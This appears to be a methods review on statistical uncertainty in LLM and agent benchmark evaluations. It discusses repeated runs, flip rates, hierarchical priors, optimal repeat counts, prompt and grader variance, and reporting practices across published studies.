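*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a hierarchical model with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a prior can also keep an estimate steady.

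Some methods with similar names don't borrow strength across questions. *Beyond the Singular* describes a hierarchical model in which each question's success probability comes from a common distribution, but Zhang and colleagues then estimate each probability from that question's own runs. This is reasonable with 50 runs per question. Their formula for the error of the average omits the small-K correction, but this hardly matters with so many runs. They assume that questions are independent draws but acknowledge that questions from the same subject or source may not be.

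Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, give each question its own uniform prior, so the other questions don't affect its estimate. A question with c successes in K runs gets an estimate of (c + 1)/(K + 2), or 5/6 for four out of four. For the six questions, the method gives an average of 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.064. The standard deviation agrees with the fixed-set standard error because the method covers only the uncertainty from rerunning. One advantage is that its intervals always have some width, while ordinary intervals shrink to zero width when every run gives the same marks.

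Hariri and colleagues designed the method to rank models, and with a uniform prior it always produces the same ranking as average accuracy. Using it to measure stability would be a mistake, because a uniform prior assumes that middling success probabilities are as common as extreme ones, and real pipelines often have many questions near 0 or 1. Even if no question's mark changed across the four runs, the estimated flip rate would be 24%, however many questions there were. For the six questions, the estimate is 29%, compared with an unbiased estimate of 19%.

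The choice of prior matters most when a team wants pass@k for more attempts than it ran. Suppose question 5, with no successes in four runs, has a true success probability of either 0 or 0.05. Four failures are likely in both cases, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 0 in the first and 99.4% in the second. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues pool information across coding tasks to estimate such figures in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They found that allowing for a separate group of tasks with zero chance of success was particularly informative when many tasks were near that boundary. The four runs alone can't establish how many tasks belong to that group, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted prior.

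Borrowing strength from other questions can also mislead when a tester cares about one particular question. The weighted average estimates how questions with the same record do on average, so it is a good guide to question 17 only if question 17 resembles the others. Assuming this is dangerous in a safety test, because attackers look for prompts on which the model behaves unusually. With a prior built from ordinary prompts, a tester could claim 99% reliability after far fewer than 299 runs, but most of the evidence would come from prompts that the attacker isn't using.

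## How many repeats to run, and when more questions are better

Every repeat costs money that a team could spend on a new question. To measure how stable the answer to one particular question is, a team has to rerun that question, possibly dozens of times. A team that wants an average score is usually better off adding new questions, because repeats reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation between runs.

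### One average on a fixed budget

With N questions and K runs of each, the squared standard error for a wider population of questions is

(between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / N

Suppose the team can pay for 2,000 answers under setting B, which has a between-question variance of 0.074 and a within-question variance of 0.118. If it asks 500 questions four times each, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If it asks 2,000 questions once each, the standard error is 1.0 points. For any fixed number of answers, N is that number divided by K, so the squared standard error becomes

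(K × between-question variance + within-question variance) / number of answers

This rises with K, so one run per question is best if new questions cost nothing extra.

They usually do cost something, because someone has to write them and check the answers. Let q be the cost of producing a question and r the cost of running it once. The total cost is N(q + Kr), and for a given budget the squared standard error is proportional to

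(between-question variance + within-question variance / K) × (q + Kr)

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. One is Kr times the between-question variance, which grows with K, and the other is q/K times the within-question variance, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

K* = √( (within-question variance / between-question variance) × (q / r) )

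If a new question costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per question (K*) for setting B is 4. On the same budget, two or eight runs per question would make the interval only 5% wider than four would, while a single run would make it 21% wider.

### The most that repeats can save

If the team can't add questions, more repeats will still shrink the within-question term, but the between-question term stays. Compared with a single run, repeats can therefore divide the squared standard error by at most

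1 + within-question variance / between-question variance

For setting B, this ceiling is 2.6. Even unlimited repeats of the 500 questions would lower the standard error only from 2.0 points to 1.2. The ceiling applies only to claims about a wider population. For a claim about these 500 questions, the standard error keeps falling towards zero as the team adds runs.

Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling for 16 models. Each model wrote solutions to 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. They graded all 15,840 solutions with LeetCode's tests. With the detailed prompt, the median ceiling was 1.34, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest ceiling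 (1.71), the reduction would be only 23%. Repeats had little variation to average out because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeats become worthwhile on this benchmark once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, which is where K* passes 1. But runs come in whole numbers, and by the same cost formula a second run isn't worthwhile until a new problem costs about seven times as much as a run.

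In their data, an interval that treats every run as a new question can also be far too narrow or far too wide, depending on what it is meant to estimate. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 runs with the detailed prompt. The pooled 95% interval is 8.6 points wide, but the correct width is 18.2 points for the wider population of problems and 4.1 points for these 99 problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for the wider population and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the 99 problems.

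With correct intervals for the wider population of problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, including any pair in the top three. If the claim is only about the 99 problems tested, the published variances imply that about half of those 12 gaps exceed 1.96 fixed-set standard errors. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat Qwen-Plus by 5.5 points, which is about 3.5 of these standard errors. The repeats helped to establish which models did better on this benchmark, but not which are better at similar problems in general.

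### Comparing two similar models

Wang reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that averaging over repeats can greatly improve a comparison. When two models with similar scores answer the same questions, the difference between their scores usually varies more from rerunning the models than from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half that due to rerunning. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth in a comparison of two training methods that started from the same model. Wang estimates that averaging many runs on HumanEval would lower the gap needed for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

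The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to one model's score, while Wang's result applies to the difference between two models' scores. Comparing similar models on the same questions removes most of the between-question variance but none of the variance from rerunning, and both models add to the latter.

Suppose two models each have a between-question variance of 0.16 and a within-question variance of 0.05, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their scores then has a between-question variance of 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.032 and a within-question variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

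| | Score of one model | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Between-question variance | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Within-question variance | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ceiling on what repeats can save | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Standard error, 500 questions, one run | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, five runs | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| Standard error, unlimited runs | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

Five runs barely improve the estimate of one score but cut the standard error of the difference by more than a third. With a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling for the difference would be only 1.6. Repeats are therefore most useful for comparing closely related pipelines, such as the versions before and after a small change.

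If new questions were free, they would still be better than repeats, even for estimating the difference between models. Asking each model 2,000 questions once gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference, compared with 1.1 for asking 500 questions four times. But a team that uses a published benchmark can't add another 1,500 questions, so repeats may be the only way to detect a small improvement.

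Temperature is a second reason for the different results. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 for most models, whereas Wang found that rerun noise tends to dominate at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. As on CRUXEval, a higher temperature tends to reduce variance between questions and increase variance within them, which raises the ceiling. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit their figures to the temperature they used and to a benchmark where most problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model.

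With enough repeats, a team can also detect differences that don't matter. In Wang's example, one model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another 61%. Many repeats would make the 1-point gap statistically significant, yet a majority vote over many answers would bring both models close to 100%. It is sensible to decide how large a gap would matter before paying for the runs.

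### Rankings from one, two and three runs

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested how often single runs ranked models in the wrong order. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems at temperature 0.7, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Of the 12 single-run rankings, 10 reversed at least one pair of models compared with the ranking based on all three runs. A second run removed about 83% of these reversals, and the researchers recommend two runs as the default.

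Comparison with the three-run ranking makes two or three runs look more reliable than they are, because that ranking includes the runs it is used to judge. Three runs agree with it perfectly by construction, and two runs supply most of its data. But the test is also strict, because eight models form 28 pairs and one reversed near-tie is enough to count a whole ranking as unstable. The top two models, Grok-4 and o3-mini, were statistically indistinguishable, so it isn't clear that either order would be wrong.

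In the paper, the standard error of a single run's score is about 2.9 points. With that standard error, if two models really differ by 2 points on these problems and their errors are independent, one run of each will rank them in the wrong order 31% of the time. Averaging two runs of each lowers this to 24%, and averaging three lowers it to 20%. This problem doesn't arise when the gap is large. When Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared the other models with Grok-4, using three runs instead of one changed none of their conclusions about statistical significance.

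They also report that going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points, which is hard to explain. If the standard error measures only variation between runs, averaging three independent runs should reduce it by 42%, and the paper describes a decline roughly in line with 1/√K. If it also includes variation between questions, the paper's mean ICC of 0.68 implies a reduction of 11%. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated runs reduce the standard error.

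Some benchmarks offer new versions of the same problems as an alternative to exact repeats. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual mathematics test, reports that four of the top ten models changed rank when the number of versions rose from three to five, while ten versions gave much the same ranking as five. It recommends five versions, partly because the confidence intervals were about twice as wide with three. But the usual small-sample (t) formula makes intervals about twice as wide with three scores as with five, even when the scores are equally scattered, so the wider intervals aren't separate evidence that rankings settle at five.

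### A pilot, or repeats on a random subset

To calculate K* or the ceiling, the team needs to know its variances. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, then using the remaining budget for new questions. They tested pilots of this size by estimating each model's ceiling from two or three runs of half the problems and comparing it with the value for the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 when they used all five runs. These errors are large, since the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. But a pilot this rough is often good enough for choosing K, because a K that is off by a factor of two reduces precision only slightly.

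Repeating only a random sample of the questions needs fewer answers than repeating all of them. For instance, the team could run setting B once on all 500 questions and a second time on 100 of them, which adds 20% to the number of answers. With a true flip rate of 23.6%, the 95% interval from the 100 pairs would typically run from about 15% to 32%. That is still wide, but narrower than the range of 0% to 38% that is possible given the single run alone.

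Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tried this approach on stored results for 16 model configurations, each with five recorded answers to 880 coding tasks. They sampled one answer for every task and a second answer for 220 random tasks, then estimated the average over each configuration's 4,400 answers. The median interval was 30.6% narrower than one based on 1,100 answers drawn at random. Covering every task helped narrow it, as did the repeats, which showed how much the unseen answers were likely to differ from the seen ones. They also prove that with one answer per task, a valid interval must stay fairly wide even if all five answers to each task agree, because the sample doesn't show whether they agree.

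The advantage depends on the data. For agents that could make up to two attempts per recorded result, the same kind of interval was narrower than the random-sampling interval in only 6 of 144 comparisons. All these intervals apply to a fixed set of recorded answers, not to new questions.

### Repeating only the surprising questions

The subset has to be random, or at least chosen without looking at the results. If the team expected a higher score from setting B and reruns only the 130 questions B got wrong, regression to the mean will inflate the score, as it did when the team retried A's failures. On average, replacing the old marks with the new ones would raise the score from 74% to 86%, and averaging the two marks for each rerun question would still raise it to 80%.

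The choice of questions also distorts the flip rate, which is 45% among the 130 rerun questions and 23.6% overall. The same bias arises whenever researchers recheck results that contradict their hypothesis but accept results that support it without rechecking them.

A rule for adding repeats can cause bias even if it treats right and wrong answers alike. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, proposes running every question a few times as a pilot, then adding runs in proportion to how much each question's results varied. This concentrates repeats where they remove the most noise, but it can cause bias if the team then averages all the runs of each question, including the pilot runs.

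Take a question with p = 0.9, and suppose the team runs it twice and adds eight runs only if the two marks differ. Both pilot runs are right 81% of the time, and the question keeps a score of 1. Both are wrong 1% of the time, and it keeps a score of 0. In the other 18% of cases, the ten runs average 0.82. The expected estimate is

0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.96

Applying this procedure to all of setting B would give an average of 77.5% instead of 74%. The team can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to decide how many more runs each question gets, with a minimum of one, and calculating the score from those later runs alone.

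*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a question, or a whole group of questions, once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. The software requires a random question order and keeps every question eligible for testing. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a 100-point scale, the scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Both sets of scores came from the same trials, so these small differences don't show that the intervals contain the true values.

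The target in the tests was a 97% interval less than 5 points wide. With 200 questions that differ as much as those in setting B, the interval for the wider population would still be about 8 points wide even with unlimited repeats. The software therefore needs its second rule, which is to stop when the interval is no longer narrowing. Neither rule is meant to show that a particular question is stable.

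### Varying the prompt and the grader

Repeating one fixed pipeline, however many times, won't show a team how much the score depends on the wording of the prompt or the choice of grader. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a check of 15 cases in which one model was expected to beat another, with ten reruns of each language-model grader. Twelve of the expected orderings held under the main grader, but only eight held under every grader that judged them. Of the seven failures, three came from disagreement between graders and two from a grader's own instability. In the other two, all the graders contradicted the expected order.

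A *crossed design* combines every question with every prompt and every grader. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains how to plan one with generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. The team first estimates how much variance each factor contributes, then works out how precise other designs would be. In a simple case with N questions, V prompts and K runs of each combination,

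squared standard error = question variance / N + prompt variance / V + question-by-prompt variance / (NV) + rerun variance / (NVK)

The question-by-prompt variance arises because some prompts suit some questions better than others. Extra prompts reduce the prompt variance, which more questions or runs do not affect. Extra prompts also reduce the rerun variance, as repeats do.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a fuller version of this formula to safety classification. Three graders judged 141 responses using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, which took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. Graders' disagreements about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. According to the formula, using three wordings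 and three graders with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. The full design, with all five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing likewise found that repeats were mostly wasted. It was better to add more questions first and then, once all 200 in the pool were in use, to add different prompts. For a first look at which factor matters most, Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 questions, two prompts and three repeats, or about 180 calls.

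If results depend on the prompt, the team has to decide how many prompts to use. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) run one reference model on 100 versions of the prompt to find the smallest number of versions whose average is usually within 1 point of the overall average. The reference model can be a cheap one. In their tests, the number needed for Llama 3.1 8B was also sufficient for Llama 3.3 70B. Other models needed different numbers, so the reference model's number is only a starting point.

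The variance shares from a crossed design don't transfer well to other studies. Messing's 44% is based on only three graders and becomes 87% when the analysis uses a logit scale. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 responses in eight languages and attributed 26% of the variance to language, but the figure was 5% without the English responses. Averaging over graders also doesn't remove any bias they all share.

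Each combination of prompt and grader is also a separate condition. An average over 15 combinations is useful to researchers who want a conclusion that doesn't depend on one wording, but less useful to a team that has settled on one prompt and wants to know whether its answers will change tomorrow. To find that out, at least some combinations need a second run. With only one run of each, there is no way to tell whether a question's answer changes because of the wording or would vary anyway.

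## How studies report runs and word their claims

Many researchers do not state how often they ran their pipeline, and those who did repeat it often leave out how far the repeats agreed. Radiology has the most detailed figures. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 studies from the end of November 2022 to the end of 2024:

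| What the study reported | Studies | Share of all 246 |
|---|---|---|
| How many times it put a query to the model | 56 | 23% |
| More than one attempt | 51 | 21% |
| How it combined the repeated answers | 42 | 17% |
| How far the repeated answers agreed | 28 | 11% |

Many of the other 190 studies probably asked each question only once, but a reader can't tell which. Few studies mentioned temperature or similar settings either (41 according to the review's table, 34 according to its text).

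Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* that most of 31 studies asked each question only once, though they give no exact count. They also worry that researchers may report only the best responses. If a team asks each question three times and keeps the best answer, it is measuring pass@3, and a pipeline with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly will appear to score 94%.

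Audits in computing cover disclosure in general more than repeated runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked whether 12 papers gave their inference settings, including whether a score came from one attempt, an average, a majority vote or the best of several. Two did so fully. The original SWE-bench paper got partial credit because it reports that each model wrote one patch per task with greedy decoding, but gives no seed or evaluation date. The rules were strict, and one person did all the scoring. The sample consists of papers that introduced benchmarks, so the result may not apply to papers that use them.

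*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found that software-engineering researchers consistently name the model version but often omit other details of how they used the model. Only 28% of the radiology studies named the version. For coding agents, *SERA* (2026) reports that many published results come from a single seed and that many claimed gains are smaller than one standard deviation of run-to-run noise. Bjarnason and colleagues also criticize agent evaluations for using a single run or too few runs.

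### What the guidelines ask for

Two guidelines for medical studies appeared in 2024, TRIPOD-LLM in July and MI-CLEAR-LLM in September. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, as Suh and colleagues describe it, researchers should report the number of attempts, explain how they combined multiple responses, and analyse the agreement between those responses. The last two items apply only to studies with repeated runs, so researchers who ran each query once can comply by reporting that they did so.

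It is too early to judge whether these guidelines work. Before TRIPOD-LLM, 27% of radiology studies gave the number of attempts, compared with 18% after it, but the difference is not statistically significant. The later studies all appeared within about five months of that guideline, so many of their authors must have submitted before they could read it.

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should") and list repeating an experiment as a "should". They also recommend that researchers justify the number of repeats and report the distribution of results for individual items, because readers need that distribution to judge how stable each answer is. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using language models to screen papers for literature reviews, recommends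 measuring how consistent the outputs are.

*SERA* gives a rule for the number of runs. It advises at least three seeds per condition and treats a result as preliminary if the effect is less than twice its standard error. For an effect of size δ this gives

n ≈ (2 × standard deviation / δ)²

With *SERA*'s median standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting a 1-point gain takes six runs. But if 1.2 points is the standard deviation of one condition's score, and both conditions vary that much, the difference between them has twice the variance and each condition needs 12 runs. Both run counts account only for the noise from rerunning on a fixed set of tasks.

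The conference checklist attached to *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) requires authors to state which sources of variability their error bars capture, and whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors. This requirement is the easiest to meet and may also be the most useful. For one run of setting B, the standard error is 1.5 points for the fixed set of questions and 2.0 for the wider population, and a reader can't tell which of these an unlabelled bar shows.

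### Steady averages reported as stability

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, goes further than the other guidelines by requiring a measure of stability, which a single-run study can't supply. But a study can meet this requirement by reporting the standard deviation of whole-benchmark scores, which gives little information about individual answers.

Ortin's own example compares two models on the 164 problems of HumanEval at temperature 2.0, chosen to exaggerate the variation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 93.4% over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B averaged 82.4% over 67 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Ortin concludes that Gemini's performance varied less, and its individual answers probably did too. If answers vary independently, the two standard deviations imply flip rates of about 4% and 14%, with 95% intervals of roughly 2.5% to 7% and 10%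 to 20%. Ortin had tested all 15,908 generated programs, so could have calculated the flip rates directly and listed the unstable problems.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) also treats the standard deviation of run scores as a measure of consistency, on a 19-question test. This measure depends heavily on the number of questions. A pipeline with a success probability of 0.7 on every question has the same flip rate however long the test is, but its score has a standard deviation of 10.5 points with 19 questions and only 2.0 with 500.

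### "Directional" results

Some researchers call a result "directional" when it falls short of statistical significance. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied a pipeline in which three language-model "advocates" score political statements and can revise their scores after seeing each other's. The study tested whether advocates move further towards the others' scores when they can see which models produced them. Dietrich ran 30 statements five times per condition with four line-ups of models. None of the differences reached two standard errors, but Dietrich calls them directional estimates that "establish the sign and approximate magnitude" of the effects.

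Calling an estimate directional doesn't establish its sign. If the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, its 95% interval includes effects in both directions. If it is one standard error above zero and there is no other information, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is negative.

The study's own numbers show how easily a sign can come from rerunning. Dietrich hid the model names in two ways, first only in the exchange between advocates and then also in the report they receive from a fact-checking model. Each time, the comparison was with a condition in which all names were visible. Those two visible conditions were identical, but they gave different results. Dietrich estimates the effect of the fact-checker's name by subtracting one visible-minus-hidden difference from the other, so the gap between the two identical conditions ends up in the estimate:

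| Line-up | Reported effect of the fact-checker's name | Gap between the two identical conditions | Effect without that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | +0.040 | +0.019 | +0.022 |
| Gemini only | +0.055 | +0.062 | −0.007 |
| GPT only | +0.084 | +0.009 | +0.075 |
| Mixed | −0.034 | +0.037 | −0.071 |

(The first row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) The paper's central finding is that the effect is positive for all three single-model line-ups and negative for the mixed one. Gemini's positive effect comes entirely from the gap between two identical conditions, and without that gap the effect is slightly negative. The last column is also noisy, so it shows that the published positive sign was unreliable but doesn't establish that Gemini's true effect is negative.

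Repeated runs can support a claim about the direction of an effect if researchers account for chance agreement. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which simulates discussions among AI agents, counts how many combinations of model, topic and network show an effect with the same sign under all three seeds. If there is no effect, three signs match a quarter of the time, so about 9 of the 36 combinations should match by chance. To be evidence of an effect, the count should be well above 9, and by a wider margin than a simple binomial test would require, because three networks share each solo run as their baseline and the 36 results are not independent.

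Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) word their claims more carefully in *MARO*. MARO is a five-agent pipeline that answers questions about Korean policy reports, and they ran it and its competitors three times on 100 questions. On a correctness scale from 0 to 2, MARO scored 0.150 higher than a plain retrieval pipeline in the first run, the same in the second and 0.030 higher in the third. The average lead was 0.060, with a 95% interval from −0.080 to +0.200. The interval from the first run alone also included zero, so even a single run would not have justified claiming a win.

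MARO also beat six variants of itself in the first run, by 0.10 to 0.19, but three of the six scored higher than MARO in both later runs. The six wins are weaker evidence than they seem because every comparison used the same unusually good run of MARO. It scored 1.54 on the answerable questions in that run, then 1.40 and 1.43 in the later two.

One other system scored below the plain pipeline in all three runs, and its interval ended just below zero. Khoeurn and colleagues report that the direction was consistent but do not claim a difference, because they had made many comparisons and one answer was ungraded. They add that their intervals apply to the saved answers and that three runs do not fully show how future runs would vary.

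### Admitting to a single run

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives a good example of how to state a limitation. Its agents reanalysed published finance papers using many alternative choices of method. The researchers ran each paper once, and they state that they therefore can't tell how much the results would change if different agents redid the work. This statement is especially useful because the same section reports a reliability of 0.93. That figure measures agreement between two halves of the analyses of the same paper, all from one run, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for agreement between runs.

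Elsewhere the limitation is just as plain but has no effect on the headline. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, had language-model agents play a survival game and varied the food each agent must pay per turn. The abstract states that cooperation follows an inverted-U curve. The limitations section states that most settings had a single game, so no confidence intervals or significance tests were possible. The numbers of trades were:

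| Food cost per turn | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 11 and 12 | 12 | 29 | 16 | 8 |

Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, 14 of which rise and then fall, so this shape would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The peak of 29 is well above the other counts and may be real. But the two games at the lowest cost, with 11 and 12 trades, are too few to support Pasichnyk's inference that games vary little. If the counts are roughly normal, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.3 to 23 trades, so variation between games could explain the jump from 12 to 29.

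In *Taming Scylla*, Villmow (2026) ran seven configurations of a coding agent once each on a "Hello World" task and accurately called this a "smoke test" of the software. All seven passed. Although each configuration ran only once, the paper attributes the low cost of one ($0.065, against $0.127 to $0.247 for the others) to its selective choice of features. That configuration had to wait until five of the others had finished, and it stored far less new text in the provider's cache, so it may have been cheaper because it reused text the earlier runs had left there. A second pass in a different order would help separate the two explanations.

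*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws claims that an earlier draft had based on a result of 0 out of 14 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. With five seeds, the same training update gave results from 0.00 to 0.86. The paper estimates that, with this much variation, a single-run gain of the size usually published in its field would have the wrong sign nearly half the time. If each seed produces a different trained model, more test questions would not have helped much, because the same model answers all the questions in a run.

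### What a second run costs

Researchers usually justify single runs by their cost. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports that one experimental run can cost up to $600. At that price, five runs cost $3,000 per condition, and a study may have a dozen conditions. The paper tried to reproduce published software-engineering results and capped its own repeats at 30 runs and $500. Baltes and colleagues report that, of the 18 papers in that attempt that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, five were complete enough to run and none fully reproduced.

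This is a good argument against five full runs, but a team can still measure stability with a smaller repeat. If 500 questions cost $600, running a random 100 of them again costs about $120 and gives a usable estimate of the flip rate. A team that can't spend more can ask 400 questions instead of 500 and repeat 100 of them. This still gives 500 answers, and for setting B the standard error for the wider population rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 points.

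The cost of repeating runs doesn't explain every single-run study. Pasichnyk's 22 games cost $50 to $100 in total, so another game at the peak would have cost less than $5, and Villmow's whole experiment cost $1.01.

Later teams can't always run the missing repeats, because providers withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks, the provider had retired four of them. Sarkar could still recheck the ranking from saved results, and found that the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of resamples, while the most consistent stayed first in only 68%. Two reasonable rules for merging repeated measurements also gave different figures for four of the eight models, which nobody could have discovered from the published averages alone.

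### Designs and the claims they support

The third row assumes that the team picks the subset at random, and the last row assumes that it keeps the mark for every question in every run.

| Design | Claims it supports | Claims it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| One run per condition | The average score, with an error bar; a difference or trend between conditions, if it is large enough for its standard error | How often answers change on a rerun; which changed answers the new condition caused; that no disturbance shifted a whole run |
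| Several runs, only the averages kept | A more precise average for these questions; how much a whole run's score varies | That individual answers are stable; which questions are unstable |
| One full run, plus a second run on a random subset | The same as one run, plus an estimate of the flip rate for the whole set | That question 17 is stable; small differences in flip rate between conditions |
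| Several full runs of every condition | The flip rate and ICC; pass^k for k up to the number of runs; how much conditions differ beyond ordinary rerun variation | That question 17 is stable, unless there are dozens of runs; stability under another prompt, grader or model version |

Whichever design a team uses, readers need to know:

- how many times it ran each condition, and which steps the runs shared, such as saved search results or a seed
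- whether the score is one run, an average, a vote or the best of several attempts
- whether the error bars cover the choice of questions, the variation between runs, or both
- how it chose the questions to repeat, if it repeated only some
- the answer and mark for each question in each run, in a file that others can download
- the model version, the settings and the dates of the runs
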